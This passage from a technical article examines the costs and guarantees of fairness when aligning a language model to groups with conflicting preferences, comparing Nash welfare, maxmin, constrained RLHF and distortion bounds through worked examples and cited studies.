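| always *a* | highest average | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0% |
| *a* 50%, *c* 50% | cheapest way to give both groups their shares | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 7.1% |
| *a* 25%, *c* 75% | highest Nash welfare | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 10.7% |
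| always *c* | maxmin | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 14.3% |
| *a* 70%, *b* 30% | random dictatorship | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 17.1% |

In every row, group A bears the whole loss and B gains. Under the 70/30 lottery, A loses as much as under the Nash policy, but B gains only two thirds as much. B also gains no more than under the equal mixture of *a* and *c*, which lowers total welfare by 7.1%. The lottery lowers it by 17.1%, so 10 percentage points of that loss bring B no benefit.

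The other policies in the table are Pareto efficient. Replacing *a* with *c* helps B with the smallest loss in average welfare. For every 0.1 that B gains this way, A loses about 0.067 and the average falls by about 0.017. Once the policy always answers *c*, B can gain more only if *b* replaces *c*, and each further gain of 0.1 lowers the average by 0.075.

How much total welfare fairness sacrifices therefore depends mostly on how good the compromise *c* is. If *c* were worth 0.8 to each group, always answering with *c* would maximise the average, Nash welfare and the minimum, so fairness would not reduce total welfare. Without *c*, giving B its proportional share would reduce total welfare by 17.1%.

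Requiring a single shared policy can reduce total welfare more than any of these guarantees does. If people care only about their own answers, separate policies give everyone a utility of 1, while the best shared policy gives an average of 0.70, which is 30% lower.

### Setting a floor directly

A developer can also choose the floor first and then maximise welfare above it. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study this approach with a fixed set of comparisons, each labelled by both a target population and a protected group. If $r_1$ is the target population's reward, $r_2$ the protected group's and $m$ the floor, the problem is

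$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] \geq m$$

The solution is ordinary RLHF with a combined reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta\,(r_1(x,y)+\lambda r_2(x,y))}$$

The number $\lambda$ is zero if the policy would meet the floor anyway. Otherwise, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the protected group's estimated reward is below the floor and lowers it while the reward is above the floor. The final $\lambda$ is the rate at which the objective falls as the floor rises. In the example, with average welfare as the objective and no KL penalty, $\lambda$ is 1/6 for floors below 0.6 and 3/4 for floors above 0.6.

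Uncertainty about the protected group's rewards lowers total welfare further. A cautious version of the algorithm aims above the floor by the margin of error in the group's estimated rewards, so that the developer can be confident the true reward meets the floor. If the developer could estimate B's utility only to within 0.05, B might end up as much as 0.1 above the floor, which would lower the average by a further 0.017. The margin is wider for a group that supplies little data, so protecting that group with confidence lowers the average more.

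The guarantee holds on average over all prompts, not for each prompt. Like the maxmin rule, it also needs a meaningful zero point for the protected group's rewards, which comparisons don't supply. Latham and Moharrami note that requiring an improvement over the reference policy would avoid this problem, although that is a different guarantee.

The experiment doesn't measure how much a floor lowers the objective. It used about 74,000 training comparisons of chatbot answers, with safety as the objective and a floor on helpfulness, so there were no social groups. The policy chose between two given answers to each prompt. Its average safety score was −1.60, up from the reference policy's −1.90, and its helpfulness score was −0.65, up from −0.89 and almost exactly at the floor. Measuring how much safety the floor gave up would require a third policy, trained for safety with no floor.

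### Worst cases

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved limits on how high the price can be. They considered $n$ parties who count equally and whose best available outcomes are each worth 1. For any convex and compact set of achievable utilities, the price is at most

$$1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}\ \text{ for Nash welfare,}\qquad 1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ for the maxmin rule.}$$

A population of nine equally large groups shows where the first formula comes from. Three groups share a favourite response, and each of the other six has its own favourite, which is worth nothing to anyone else. Always giving the shared favourite produces an average welfare of 3/9, or 0.33. The Nash policy gives the shared favourite a third of the time and each of the others a ninth, for an average of 0.19. The loss is 44%, which is the limit for nine groups.

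If $k$ of the $n$ groups share a favourite, the Nash policy achieves a fraction $(k+n/k-1)/n$ of the maximum average, which is lowest when $k=\sqrt n$. The maxmin rule gives every favourite the same probability, $1/(n-k+1)$, and achieves a fraction $n/\big(k(n-k+1)\big)$, which is lowest when just over half the groups, $(n+1)/2$, share a favourite. For example, if five of nine groups share a favourite, the maxmin rule loses 64% of the maximum average.

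To prove that no other population does worse under Nash welfare, we replace the set of achievable utilities with a larger, simpler one. Every achievable combination of utilities $u_i$ satisfies the condition for proportional fairness, $\frac1n\sum_i u_i/u_i^{\text{Nash}} \leq 1$. We enlarge the set to include every combination that satisfies this condition and gives nobody a utility above 1. The Nash outcome stays the same and the maximum average utility can't fall, so the price of fairness can't fall either. It is therefore enough to check sets of this form.

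*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) derives the exact limit for Nash welfare and shows that the 2011 limit is slightly too high unless $\sqrt n$ is a whole number.

| Equal parties | Nash welfare, 2011 limit | Nash welfare, exact limit | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The losses in the example, 10.7% and 14.3%, exceed the limits for two parties because A and B don't count equally. Giving up some of A's utility to help B lowers total welfare more when A is 70% of the population. A similar argument for two groups of 70% and 30% gives limits of 17.1% for Nash welfare and 28.6% for maxmin, and both are reached when there is no compromise. A developer can also treat the population as ten equal parties, seven of them identical, but the limits for ten parties are far too pessimistic for this case.

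The figures for 100 parties come from unusual populations, which makes them a weaker argument against fairness guarantees than they first appear. In the worst case for Nash welfare, ten parties share a favourite and the other 90 agree with nobody. Even the best shared policy has an average welfare of only 0.10 in this case, compared with 0.019 for the Nash policy. Such a population supports using separate policies more than it supports maximising the average.

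### Applying the limits to a language model

For policies within a fixed KL distance of the reference policy, the set of achievable utilities is still convex and compact, as required, but the assumption that everyone's best outcome is worth 1 is less safe. If the reference policy rarely produces B's favourite response, the best policy for B within that distance may be worth only 0.2 to B, while A can still get 1. For two equal parties with these best outcomes, maximizing Nash welfare can lose up to 40% of total welfare, compared with 6.7% when both best outcomes are worth 1, according to the exact limits in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*. The limits rise as the parties' best outcomes become more unequal, and are highest when one party can gain a lot and all the others very little.

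A developer could rescale each group's utilities so that its best available policy is worth 1. According to the paper, this is legitimate when utilities only represent preferences, but not when they have natural units, such as years of life for transplant patients or money for a firm. Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural unit, so rescaling them is defensible, but it changes the measured welfare loss. In the example, dividing B's utilities by five leaves the Nash policy unchanged but raises its welfare loss from 10.7% to 26.1%. The loss under maxmin rises more, from 14.3% to 74.8%, because the maxmin policy also changes.

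Training with a KL penalty doesn't maximise average welfare, even if average welfare is the only other term in the objective. A policy trained for fairness could therefore end up further from the reference policy and have higher average welfare than one trained for average welfare. The price-of-fairness formula applies only to policies compared under the same limit on KL divergence from the reference.

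### Measured losses

Losses outside constructed examples can be much smaller than the worst-case limits. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* reports earlier work that found a small loss in a standard model of kidney exchange, and a study of U.S. heart transplants in which proportional fairness caused a smaller loss than maxmin fairness. Both cases involve dividing scarce organs, though, and a chatbot's answers are not scarce in that way.

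Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) made the closest measurement for language models in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google, on international survey questions and treated each country as a group. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers. The next table shows how well its rankings matched the countries' predicted preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top positions. Each cell gives the average across countries, then the score of the worst-served country.

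| Reward used in training | Train on the average | Train on the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.41 |
| Weighted position score | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| Exact match | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.41 |

Training on the minimum lowered the average by 4% to 9%, but it raised the worst-served country's score in only one of the three runs, by 0.01. Because the loss brought little or no benefit to the worst-served country, it suggests that the training method worked badly, not that fairness requires a lower average. The paper's text reports that the worst-served country scored 0.61 under the paper's adaptive rule in the middle row. According to its table, 0.61 was the average, and the worst-served country scored 0.45, less than it did when the model trained on the average.

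The way these experiments define the minimum may also contribute to the loss. They take the lowest score on each question separately, while the maxmin rule looks at each group's utility over all questions. In the earlier example with two questions, both groups got a utility of 0.9 when each got its preferred answer on the question it cared about. Suppose each question also had a compromise answer that both groups valued at 60% of their best answer. Maximizing the lowest score on each question would select the compromise both times and leave each group with 0.6. The policy that gives both groups 0.9 satisfies maxmin over the two questions together and has the highest possible average, so it loses no welfare.

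Srewa and colleagues add that the groups in their survey data may agree relatively easily, so the loss could be larger where preferences conflict more sharply.

A reinforcement learning experiment without language models shows a different kind of loss. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) added fairness penalties to the training of agents, some of which had a sensitive attribute. As outcomes became fairer, agents with and without the attribute lost similar amounts of reward, which the paper describes as a shared sacrifice. But if the original policy is still available, a policy that leaves both groups worse off is inefficient, and maximising Nash welfare or applying leximin can't lead to it. Penalising the gap between groups can produce such a policy because lowering the better-off group's reward also closes the gap.

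A fairer method sometimes also does better on average, as Gopinadh and colleagues found when they replaced one poor reward model with three. But predicting people's choices more accurately doesn't resolve their conflict over what a shared policy should do.

### Equal accuracy is not equal welfare

Choi and colleagues tested what happens to accuracy when a reward model has to treat demographic groups alike. Their method, FARO, fits a Bradley–Terry reward subject to one of three constraints from research on fair prediction. Each concerns the probability that the reward model assigns to the response people actually preferred:

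- **Demographic parity:** the average probability is the same for every group.
- **Equalised odds:** it is the same for every group among the comparisons the model ranks correctly, and also among those it ranks incorrectly.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** it is the same for every group among people who share some attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age in a chatbot for education.

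During training, the method increases the penalty on any constraint the reward model violates. It compares each group with a single reference group because comparing every pair would be slow.

They trained on PRISM, a preference dataset that records people's demographic attributes, and tested three small open models on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, and a biased model answers them with a stereotype. Bias on these ambiguous questions fell for all three models under all three constraints. The largest drop was for Gemma-2-2B under demographic parity, from 14.7 to 6.8. Across ambiguous and unambiguous questions, changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.9 percentage points to a gain of 4.4.

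So accuracy fell little compared with the original models. But a reward model trained on the same data without constraints might have been more accurate, and the difference between it and FARO would be the accuracy lost to the constraints. Accuracy on BBQ also doesn't measure average welfare, because the test's right answers don't depend on anyone's preferences.

Demographic parity also differs from envy-freeness and from the guarantees for shared policies. It requires the reward model to predict every group's choices equally well, which does little to constrain what the groups receive. In the example, suppose every pair of responses is equally common in the data. A single reward then satisfies demographic parity whenever it scores *a* and *b* equally, whatever score it gives *c*. If *c* scores highest, a policy trained hard on that reward always answers *c*, and total welfare is 14.3% below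 its maximum. If *c* scores lowest and the reference policy is neutral, the trained policy picks *a* or *b* with equal probability, and total welfare is 28.6% below its maximum. Both rewards satisfy demographic parity, even though both groups prefer the first policy.

### Whether average welfare is the right yardstick

By definition, no policy has higher average welfare than the average-maximising one, so every other rule appears to match it at best. But that policy can also show a large loss when policies are compared with the best possible score on a different measure. The next table shows each policy's loss on three measures, relative to the best possible score on each.

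| Policy | Loss in average welfare | Loss in Nash welfare | Loss for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| always *a* | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| *a* 50%, *c* 50% | 7.1% | 2.8% | 50% |
| *a* 25%, *c* 75% | 10.7% | 0% | 25% |
| always *c* | 14.3% | 2.1% | 0% |
| *a* 70%, *b* 30% | 17.1% | 11.5% | 50% |

Always answering *a* gives B nothing, so its Nash welfare is zero. A supporter of Nash welfare could therefore say that maximizing total welfare loses 100% of Nash welfare, which is no more neutral than saying that maximizing Nash welfare loses 10.7% of total welfare.

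The three yardsticks belong to one family, the generalised means, which *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) sets out for parties of equal weight. With groups weighted by size, the family is

$$M_p(\pi) = \Big(\sum_u w_u\,U_u(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is average welfare. It approaches Nash welfare as $p$ goes to zero, and the utility of the worst-off group as $p$ goes to minus infinity. A lower $p$ means a stronger aversion to inequality. In the example, always answering *c* is better than always answering *a* for any $p$ below about 0.70. With $p=0.5$, the best policy answers *c* 54% of the time, and its average welfare is 7.7% below the maximum.

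The argument for using the average is that it counts a given gain equally no matter who receives it. When the policy moves from *a* to *c*, 70% of people each lose 0.4, and they may reasonably ask why. Someone who thinks a gain matters more to a person who has nothing will answer that B's gain of 0.6 justifies those losses. This disagreement is about ethics, so measuring the loss in average welfare more precisely won't resolve it.

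Some losses occur whichever welfare measure is used. The 70/30 lottery does worse than the Nash policy in every column because it is worse for B and no better for A. Comparisons of rules should therefore separate this waste from transfers between groups, and report each group's utility alongside the average.

### What data would settle the size of the cost

The most useful experiment would start from one reference policy and train several others to the same KL distance, one for average welfare and the rest for Nash welfare, maxmin and a range of floors. People from each group who had no part in the training would then judge how much better one answer is than another. The results would show how much average welfare falls for each improvement in a group's utility. If the worst-off group's score weren't highest under the maxmin policy, the experimenters would know that the training had failed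 and wouldn't attribute the loss in average welfare to the fairness guarantee.

The developer would also need to know how often people ask contested questions. Suppose 2% of questions have the same values as the example, and on the rest everyone agrees and the model always gives the best answer. Always choosing the compromise on the contested questions then lowers average welfare over all use by 0.2%. If half of all questions were contested, the loss would be 5.9%. A sample of real prompts, with several labels per prompt from people in each group, would show which figure is closer and whether there are compromises as good as *c*.

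## Whether the collected feedback is enough to deliver a guarantee

The available feedback may not be enough to deliver the guarantee a developer has chosen. Suppose group A values the compromise *c* at 0.9 instead of 0.6. Everyone still ranks the three responses the same way, but always answering *c* now gives higher average welfare than always answering *a* (0.81 versus 0.70). The Nash-optimal policy also changes, from answering *c* 75% of the time to always answering *c*. If annotators always pick the response they prefer, the two cases produce identical data, however many comparisons the developer collects.

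**Distortion** measures how much a rule can lose in this way. It is the largest ratio of the best possible average welfare to the average welfare the rule achieves, across all utilities that fit the comparisons. If *c* is worth 0.9 to A, the ratio for always answering *a* is 0.81/0.70 = 1.16. If *c* is worth almost 1 to both groups, the ratio rises to 1.43. Always answering *c* has no finite distortion, because *c* could be worth almost nothing to either group.

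In general, rankings alone support only very weak guarantees. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that, without assumptions about utilities, no rule that picks a single winner has bounded distortion. With many voters, the best lottery then picks a winner uniformly at random, which amounts to ignoring the votes.

### What noisy choices reveal

Real annotators are inconsistent, especially when two responses are close in value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show how much this helps. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between two responses' utilities multiplied by a number $\kappa$. People choose the response they value more more reliably when $\kappa$ is higher. At $\kappa = 4.6$, a person picks the worst possible response over the best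 possible one 1% of the time.

At that value, noise makes the two cases in the example distinguishable. About 62% of comparisons between *a* and *c* favour *a* when *c* is worth 0.6 to group A, but only 45% do when *c* is worth 0.9, because A's members then choose *a* less consistently.

But anonymous comparisons still mix people who care a little with people who care a lot. Suppose 2.3% of the population value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everybody else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. With $\kappa = 4.6$, every comparison splits evenly, because the few people who prefer the special response almost always vote for it, while the many who don't vote against it only slightly more than half the time. The special response has about 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but the data don't distinguish it from the rest, so a rule can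 select it only by chance, which is unlikely when there are many responses.

Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that no rule that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is close to 1 when $\kappa$ is small and close to $\kappa/2$ when it is large. With more comparisons per person, the limit still applies to any rule that gives a response little probability when it loses every head-to-head contest. The construction needs nearly everyone to care almost nothing about the outcome. If each group's best response is worth 1, as in the example with A and B, this population can't occur, so the limit may be too pessimistic there.

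Nash learning achieves the limit exactly. The Bradley–Terry curve $\sigma$ bends, but straight lines bound it from above and below, which gives

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; \kappa\big(\tfrac14 W(y) - \ell\, W(y')\big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}{\kappa}$$

where $W$ is average welfare. A Nash-learning policy wins at least half the time against any available policy, including the one with the highest average welfare. If we average the inequality over the responses of those two policies, the left-hand side is at least zero. The Nash-learning policy therefore achieves at least a fraction $4\ell$ of the maximum, and $1/(4\ell)$ equals $D$.

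RLHF without a KL limit picks the Borda winner. The Borda score compares each response with an average opponent instead of the best one, so the proof has to use the inequality twice and the bound becomes $D^2$.

| Method | No limit on drift | KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per person | at least $D$ | at least $D$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| RLHF | at most $D^2$, and at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large | can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

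With $\kappa = 4.6$, $D$ is 2.34 and $D^2$ is 5.5. Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee, but by itself it ensures only 43% of the best possible average. In the original example, always answering *b* meets that standard, with an average of 0.30 against a maximum of 0.70. Nash learning wouldn't choose *b* there, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

### RLHF with a limited budget for change

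The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the reference policy produces. Suppose a 5% minority has different tastes from everyone else, and $\kappa$ is again 4.6.

| Response | Worth to the 95% | Worth to the 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

Response 3 appears in comparisons a hundred times as often as either of the others, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The KL limit therefore keeps response 3 rare, and training effectively only shifts probability between responses 1 and 2.

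Nearly all the evidence about responses 1 and 2 comes from comparisons with response 3. Response 2 wins 5.9% of its comparisons, mostly because of the minority, and response 1 wins 5.0%. The fitted reward is therefore higher for response 2, so RLHF chooses it, although response 1 has four times the average utility. As $\kappa$ grows, a smaller minority can cause this error, and the loss grows exponentially. Gölz and colleagues show that if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no bound for a given $\kappa$.

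Nash learning avoids this because it compares whole policies that the KL limit allows. Its proof requires only that the set of available policies be closed and convex. The proof also covers training with a KL penalty, if the trained policy is compared only with policies no further from the reference policy than it is.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the mismatch causes the problem, rather than RLHF itself. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyse a version of RLHF that clips the learned rewards. Let $\Gamma$ be a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the reference policy produces it. In a regime they call representative, its distortion grows in proportion to $\kappa\Gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, distortion grows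 in proportion to $\kappa$, the same order as under the best possible rule.

The example supports their diagnosis. If the developer had sampled the comparisons from the reference policy, nearly all would have been between responses 1 and 2. About 70% of those would have favoured response 1, and RLHF would have chosen it.

The two papers' results are compatible, because the exponential example is still correct and Gölz and colleagues had left the case of matching distributions open. The papers differ on how much the example should worry a developer. Gölz and colleagues prefer Nash learning because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the comparisons were sampled. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and presents the results as theoretical support for RLHF.

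I find the reply persuasive for a developer who collects fresh comparisons of the reference policy's own answers. It is less persuasive for one who reuses comparisons of another model's answers, because the size of $\Gamma$ may be unknown. Even when the comparisons come from the reference policy, the reply shows that RLHF is optimal only up to a constant, whereas Nash learning achieves the exact limit.

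### A bound for each group

Low distortion doesn't protect group B. In the original example, always answering *a* has a distortion of 1, the best possible.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* extends the bound to groups, provided that different groups may get different policies. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately on each. Overlapping groups are harder because someone may be both a nurse and a grandparent but gets only one policy, and $K$ groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations. The paper's algorithm keeps one lottery over responses for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of that user's groups, collects a single comparison from the user, and updates all of those lotteries.

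With enough data, every group gets at least $1/D$ of the average utility it would have under its own best fixed lottery. If members of a group largely agree on a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, that group loses almost nothing. The experiment used human ratings of four coffees and trained on one simulated comparison per respondent. The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so it got about 93% of the value of its best fixed lottery instead of 78%.

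The guarantee for finite samples is much weaker. Let $m$ be the number of responses, $T$ the number of users and $p$ a group's share of them. The most that any fixed lottery could beat the learned policy by within the group, in wins minus losses, shrinks roughly like

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{T p}}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. This rate requires the algorithm to choose what to ask about, by pairing a response from the current policy with a random rival. If it asks about random pairs, $m(m-1)/2$ replaces $m-1$, which with 100 responses means 4,950 instead of 99. With the paper's constants, four responses, five groups, no KL limit and 95% confidence, bringing the margin down to 0.1 takes about 200,000 users from the group. That is for a single prompt. The constants reflect the worst case, so real groups may need far fewer, but a developer who wants a proof of fairness for a group of 1%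 can't expect one from an ordinary dataset.

### Why one comparison per annotator is too few

Maxmin and Nash welfare require information that single comparisons can't supply, no matter how many are collected. For example, suppose there are two towns where responses differ only in which side they take and how much detail they give. In the first town, half the people want one side, half want the other, and nobody cares about detail. In the second, half like detail, half dislike it, and nobody cares about sides. Choices between any two responses split evenly in both towns, even though a fair policy should avoid taking sides in the first and avoid giving very little or very much detail in the second.

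Two people with exactly opposite tastes cast opposing votes in every comparison, so the vote totals don't reveal what those tastes are. Their tastes also cancel out in average welfare, so a developer who cares only about the average loses nothing by missing them. But they still affect the minimum and the product of individual welfare.

Asking each person for a second comparison solves the problem. Everyone sees two pairs of responses, and the responses in each pair are equally detailed but support opposite sides. In the first town, people tend to pick the same side both times, while in the second town, each person's two answers are unrelated.

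*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves what different amounts of feedback can reveal when each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average welfare, but it can't reveal the second moment of the weights, which describes how far people's tastes spread out in each direction. Asking each person for either two comparisons or one graded comparison, in which they also say how much better a response is, reveals the whole distribution of weights, including its second moment.

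The claim about the average is compatible with the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved, because they allow each person's utilities for different responses to vary freely, whereas assuming that utilities are a weighted sum of known features rules out most such populations. If people choose without noise, the strength of each person's tastes must also be fixed in advance, because doubling all of someone's weights would change the average but none of their choices.

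Chidambaram and colleagues, whose minimax-regret method infers groups from comparisons, studied noisy Bradley–Terry choices. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises their argument, binary labels can mix the signals of different subpopulations in ways that later analysis cannot undo without further structure. They recommend collecting feedback on three responses at a time. A ranking of three responses contains three comparisons from one person, so it also shows which preferences go together. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for asking people to pick the best of three, and add that the time an annotator takes can indicate how strong a preference is.

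All these results depend on knowing which answers came from the same person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* notes that current practice typically treats annotators as anonymous and their comparisons as independent. A developer who already collects dozens of labels from each annotator could get much of the missing information by storing an anonymised identifier with each label.

Even the full distribution of tastes doesn't supply the zero point that Nash welfare and the maxmin rule need.

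### Learning several groups' rewards from limited data

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies what a developer can guarantee with a fixed dataset that records which group, or party, made each comparison. In its motivating example, two equal parties value three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, in opposite orders. The pooled comparisons all split evenly, so a single reward model can't identify the middle response as the compromise. With party labels, the developer can learn two reward models and select the response that gives both parties 0.5. A coin toss between the parties' favorite responses would also give each party 0.5 on average, so the labels help here only if the developer wants the same answer every time. In the example with groups A and B, where *c* is worth more than a coin toss to both, the labels help even if the developer would accept a coin toss.

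Training a separate reward model for each party leaves little data per model, so Zhong and colleagues assume that the parties' tastes share a hidden structure. They model each party's reward as a weighted sum of features, and each party's weights as a combination of the same few directions. With 1,000 features, 20 parties and five directions, separate models require estimating 20,000 numbers, while the shared version requires about 5,100. Every party's comparisons help to estimate the directions, so each party needs only enough data to estimate five numbers of its own. A party whose tastes lie outside the shared directions gets a poor model however much data it supplies.

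The policy is then chosen pessimistically. For each party $i$, the method finds the set of rewards that are plausible given the data, and writes $\underline U_i(\pi)$ for the lowest utility that any of them gives policy $\pi$. It chooses

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi\; F\big(\underline U_1(\pi),\dots,\underline U_M(\pi)\big)$$

where $F$ is the average, the Nash product or the minimum. Pessimism stops the policy from exploiting a response that merely looks good because nobody has tested it. The guarantees bound how far the result falls short of the best policy for the chosen $F$. The shortfall depends on the number of parties, the shared structure, and how well the comparisons cover the responses that a good policy would use.

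Caution about uncertain values can hurt a group with little data. Suppose the developer knows all the values in the original example except B's value for *c*, which is really 0.6 but might be as low as 0.3. At 0.3, mixing *a* and *b* looks better for both groups than *c*. The pessimistic Nash policy therefore drops *c*, the compromise, and gives *a* 70% of the time and *b* 30%. B's utility is 0.30 instead of the 0.45 it would get with accurate estimates, and A's is unchanged.

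#### Approximate efficiency and the Pigou–Dalton principle

Estimated rewards also turn exact guarantees into approximate ones. If the logarithm of a policy's Nash welfare is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, no other available policy can multiply every group's utility by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$, because that would push Nash welfare above its maximum. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no other available policy can improve every group's utility by more than about 5%.

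This approximate form of Pareto efficiency is much weaker for small groups. It allows a group of size $w$ to miss an improvement that would harm nobody, help only that group, and multiply its utility by up to $e^{\varepsilon/w}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, group B could miss an 18% improvement that would take nothing from A, and a group of 1% could miss an improvement by a factor of almost 150.

The **Pigou–Dalton principle**, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, is a standard test of whether a welfare measure favours equality. Suppose person $i$ has more utility than person $j$, and we move an amount $\delta$, smaller than the gap between them, from $i$ to $j$. Nobody else is affected. The principle requires that

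$$F(\dots,u_i-\delta,\dots,u_j+\delta,\dots) \;\geq\; F(\dots,u_i,\dots,u_j,\dots)$$

and its strict version requires the welfare measure to rise. Nash welfare meets the strict version when utilities are positive, since the product of the two utilities grows by $\delta(u_i-u_j-\delta)$. Leximin meets it too. The average meets only the weak version, because the transfer leaves the total unchanged.

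The principle covers only transfers that preserve the total, which limits the disputes it can settle. Moving from always *a* to always *c* lowers the average by 0.10, because A's losses subtract 0.28 and B's gains add 0.18, so the principle doesn't determine which is better. When utilities are estimated, a rule may also transfer from the worse-off to the better-off by mistake. If each of two estimates can be off by 0.1, a measured gap of less than 0.2 doesn't show who is better off.

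Zhong and colleagues also use a pessimistic version of the maximal lottery to cover parties with cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent. Throughout, they take the parties and their weights as given and assume that people answer honestly.

### Whom to ask next

If a group's guarantee is weak because its data are scarce, the developer can collect more from that group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of human labels when a language model predicts the rest of each person's preferences. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so the developer could use the same number of labels to raise average accuracy or to help the people whose preferences the model predicts worst.

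They score each person $i$ by the accuracy of that person's labels, $U_i$. It equals 1 minus the average squared error of the model's guesses, and a comparison that a human has labelled counts as having no error. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is then approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\; (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the expected error that the answer would remove, $M$ is the number of comparisons per person, and $w_i$ is a priority that the developer sets. The constant $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 in the experiments. $\rho$ controls how much to favour people with inaccurate labels. With $\rho = 1$, it makes no difference whose labels improve. With $\rho = -5$, the setting in the main tests, removing the same error is worth about 2.5 times as much for a person whose label accuracy is 0.7 as for one whose accuracy is 0.9.

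Nobody knows the error of a guess before asking the person, so the method estimates it from other models. Suppose the main model is 90% sure that someone prefers the first response. The expected squared error is 0.09 if the other models agree on average, but 0.41 if they are evenly divided, which makes the comparison worth asking about. The method repeatedly picks the question with the highest value and updates that person's score. This greedy procedure finds the best set of questions for the estimated scores, because each extra answer from the same person adds no more value than the last.

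Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average accuracy can leave a group below its required minimum even when the budget could meet every group's, and that suitable priorities fix this. If $\rho$ is negative enough, the method instead maximises the accuracy of the worst-served person's labels.

Tests on simulated people from four regions used true labels for 20% of comparisons, giving extra priority to a target group and to people whose labels were inaccurate. Training policies on the result closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average predictive score between training only on the model's guesses and training only on true labels. Predictions also improved for people who weren't in the training data. However, the true labels were synthetic preferences already in the dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether real people would answer as informatively.

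### When an answer isn't a preference

All these methods treat a recorded choice as evidence of what someone values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that it often isn't. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

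They distinguish a genuine preference from three other sources of an answer. An annotator may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. An annotator may also form a preference on the spot, which depends on wording or on the order of the responses. Or the question may be flawed, for example because "helpful" means informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

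Repeating a question in a later session helps detect missing opinions, and rewording it helps detect constructed ones. Neither check reveals that annotators mean different things by "helpful", because each annotator may apply their own meaning consistently. If two groups understand the word differently, an apparent conflict of values may call for a clearer question instead of a fairer rule. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that a forced choice between two responses can hide people who would otherwise have answered "neither", so an even split may not mean that people are divided.

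Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of removing the most inconsistent annotators from PRISM and PluriHarms, another dataset of human judgements. Removing them reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random error, removing those annotators should have left the averages roughly unchanged. But they may also have held different views from the annotators who remained, so the shift doesn't show that the remaining ratings are closer to what the population wants.

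The distortion results rely on how consistently people choose between two responses to measure how much they care. But rushing also makes choices inconsistent, so a hurried annotator's labels can look like those of someone who finds the responses nearly equal. If a developer pays members of B less per label and they hurry, the fitted model will understate how much the choice matters to them.

Discarding inconsistent annotators can also reduce a group's influence. If the filter removes a third of B's annotators and none of A's, B's share of the data falls from 30% to 22%, and so does its proportional share. A developer can prevent this by weighting the remaining annotators so that each group keeps its share of the population, provided that those who remain want the same things as those removed.

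## Whose preferences count: defining groups, strategic answers and objectionable demands

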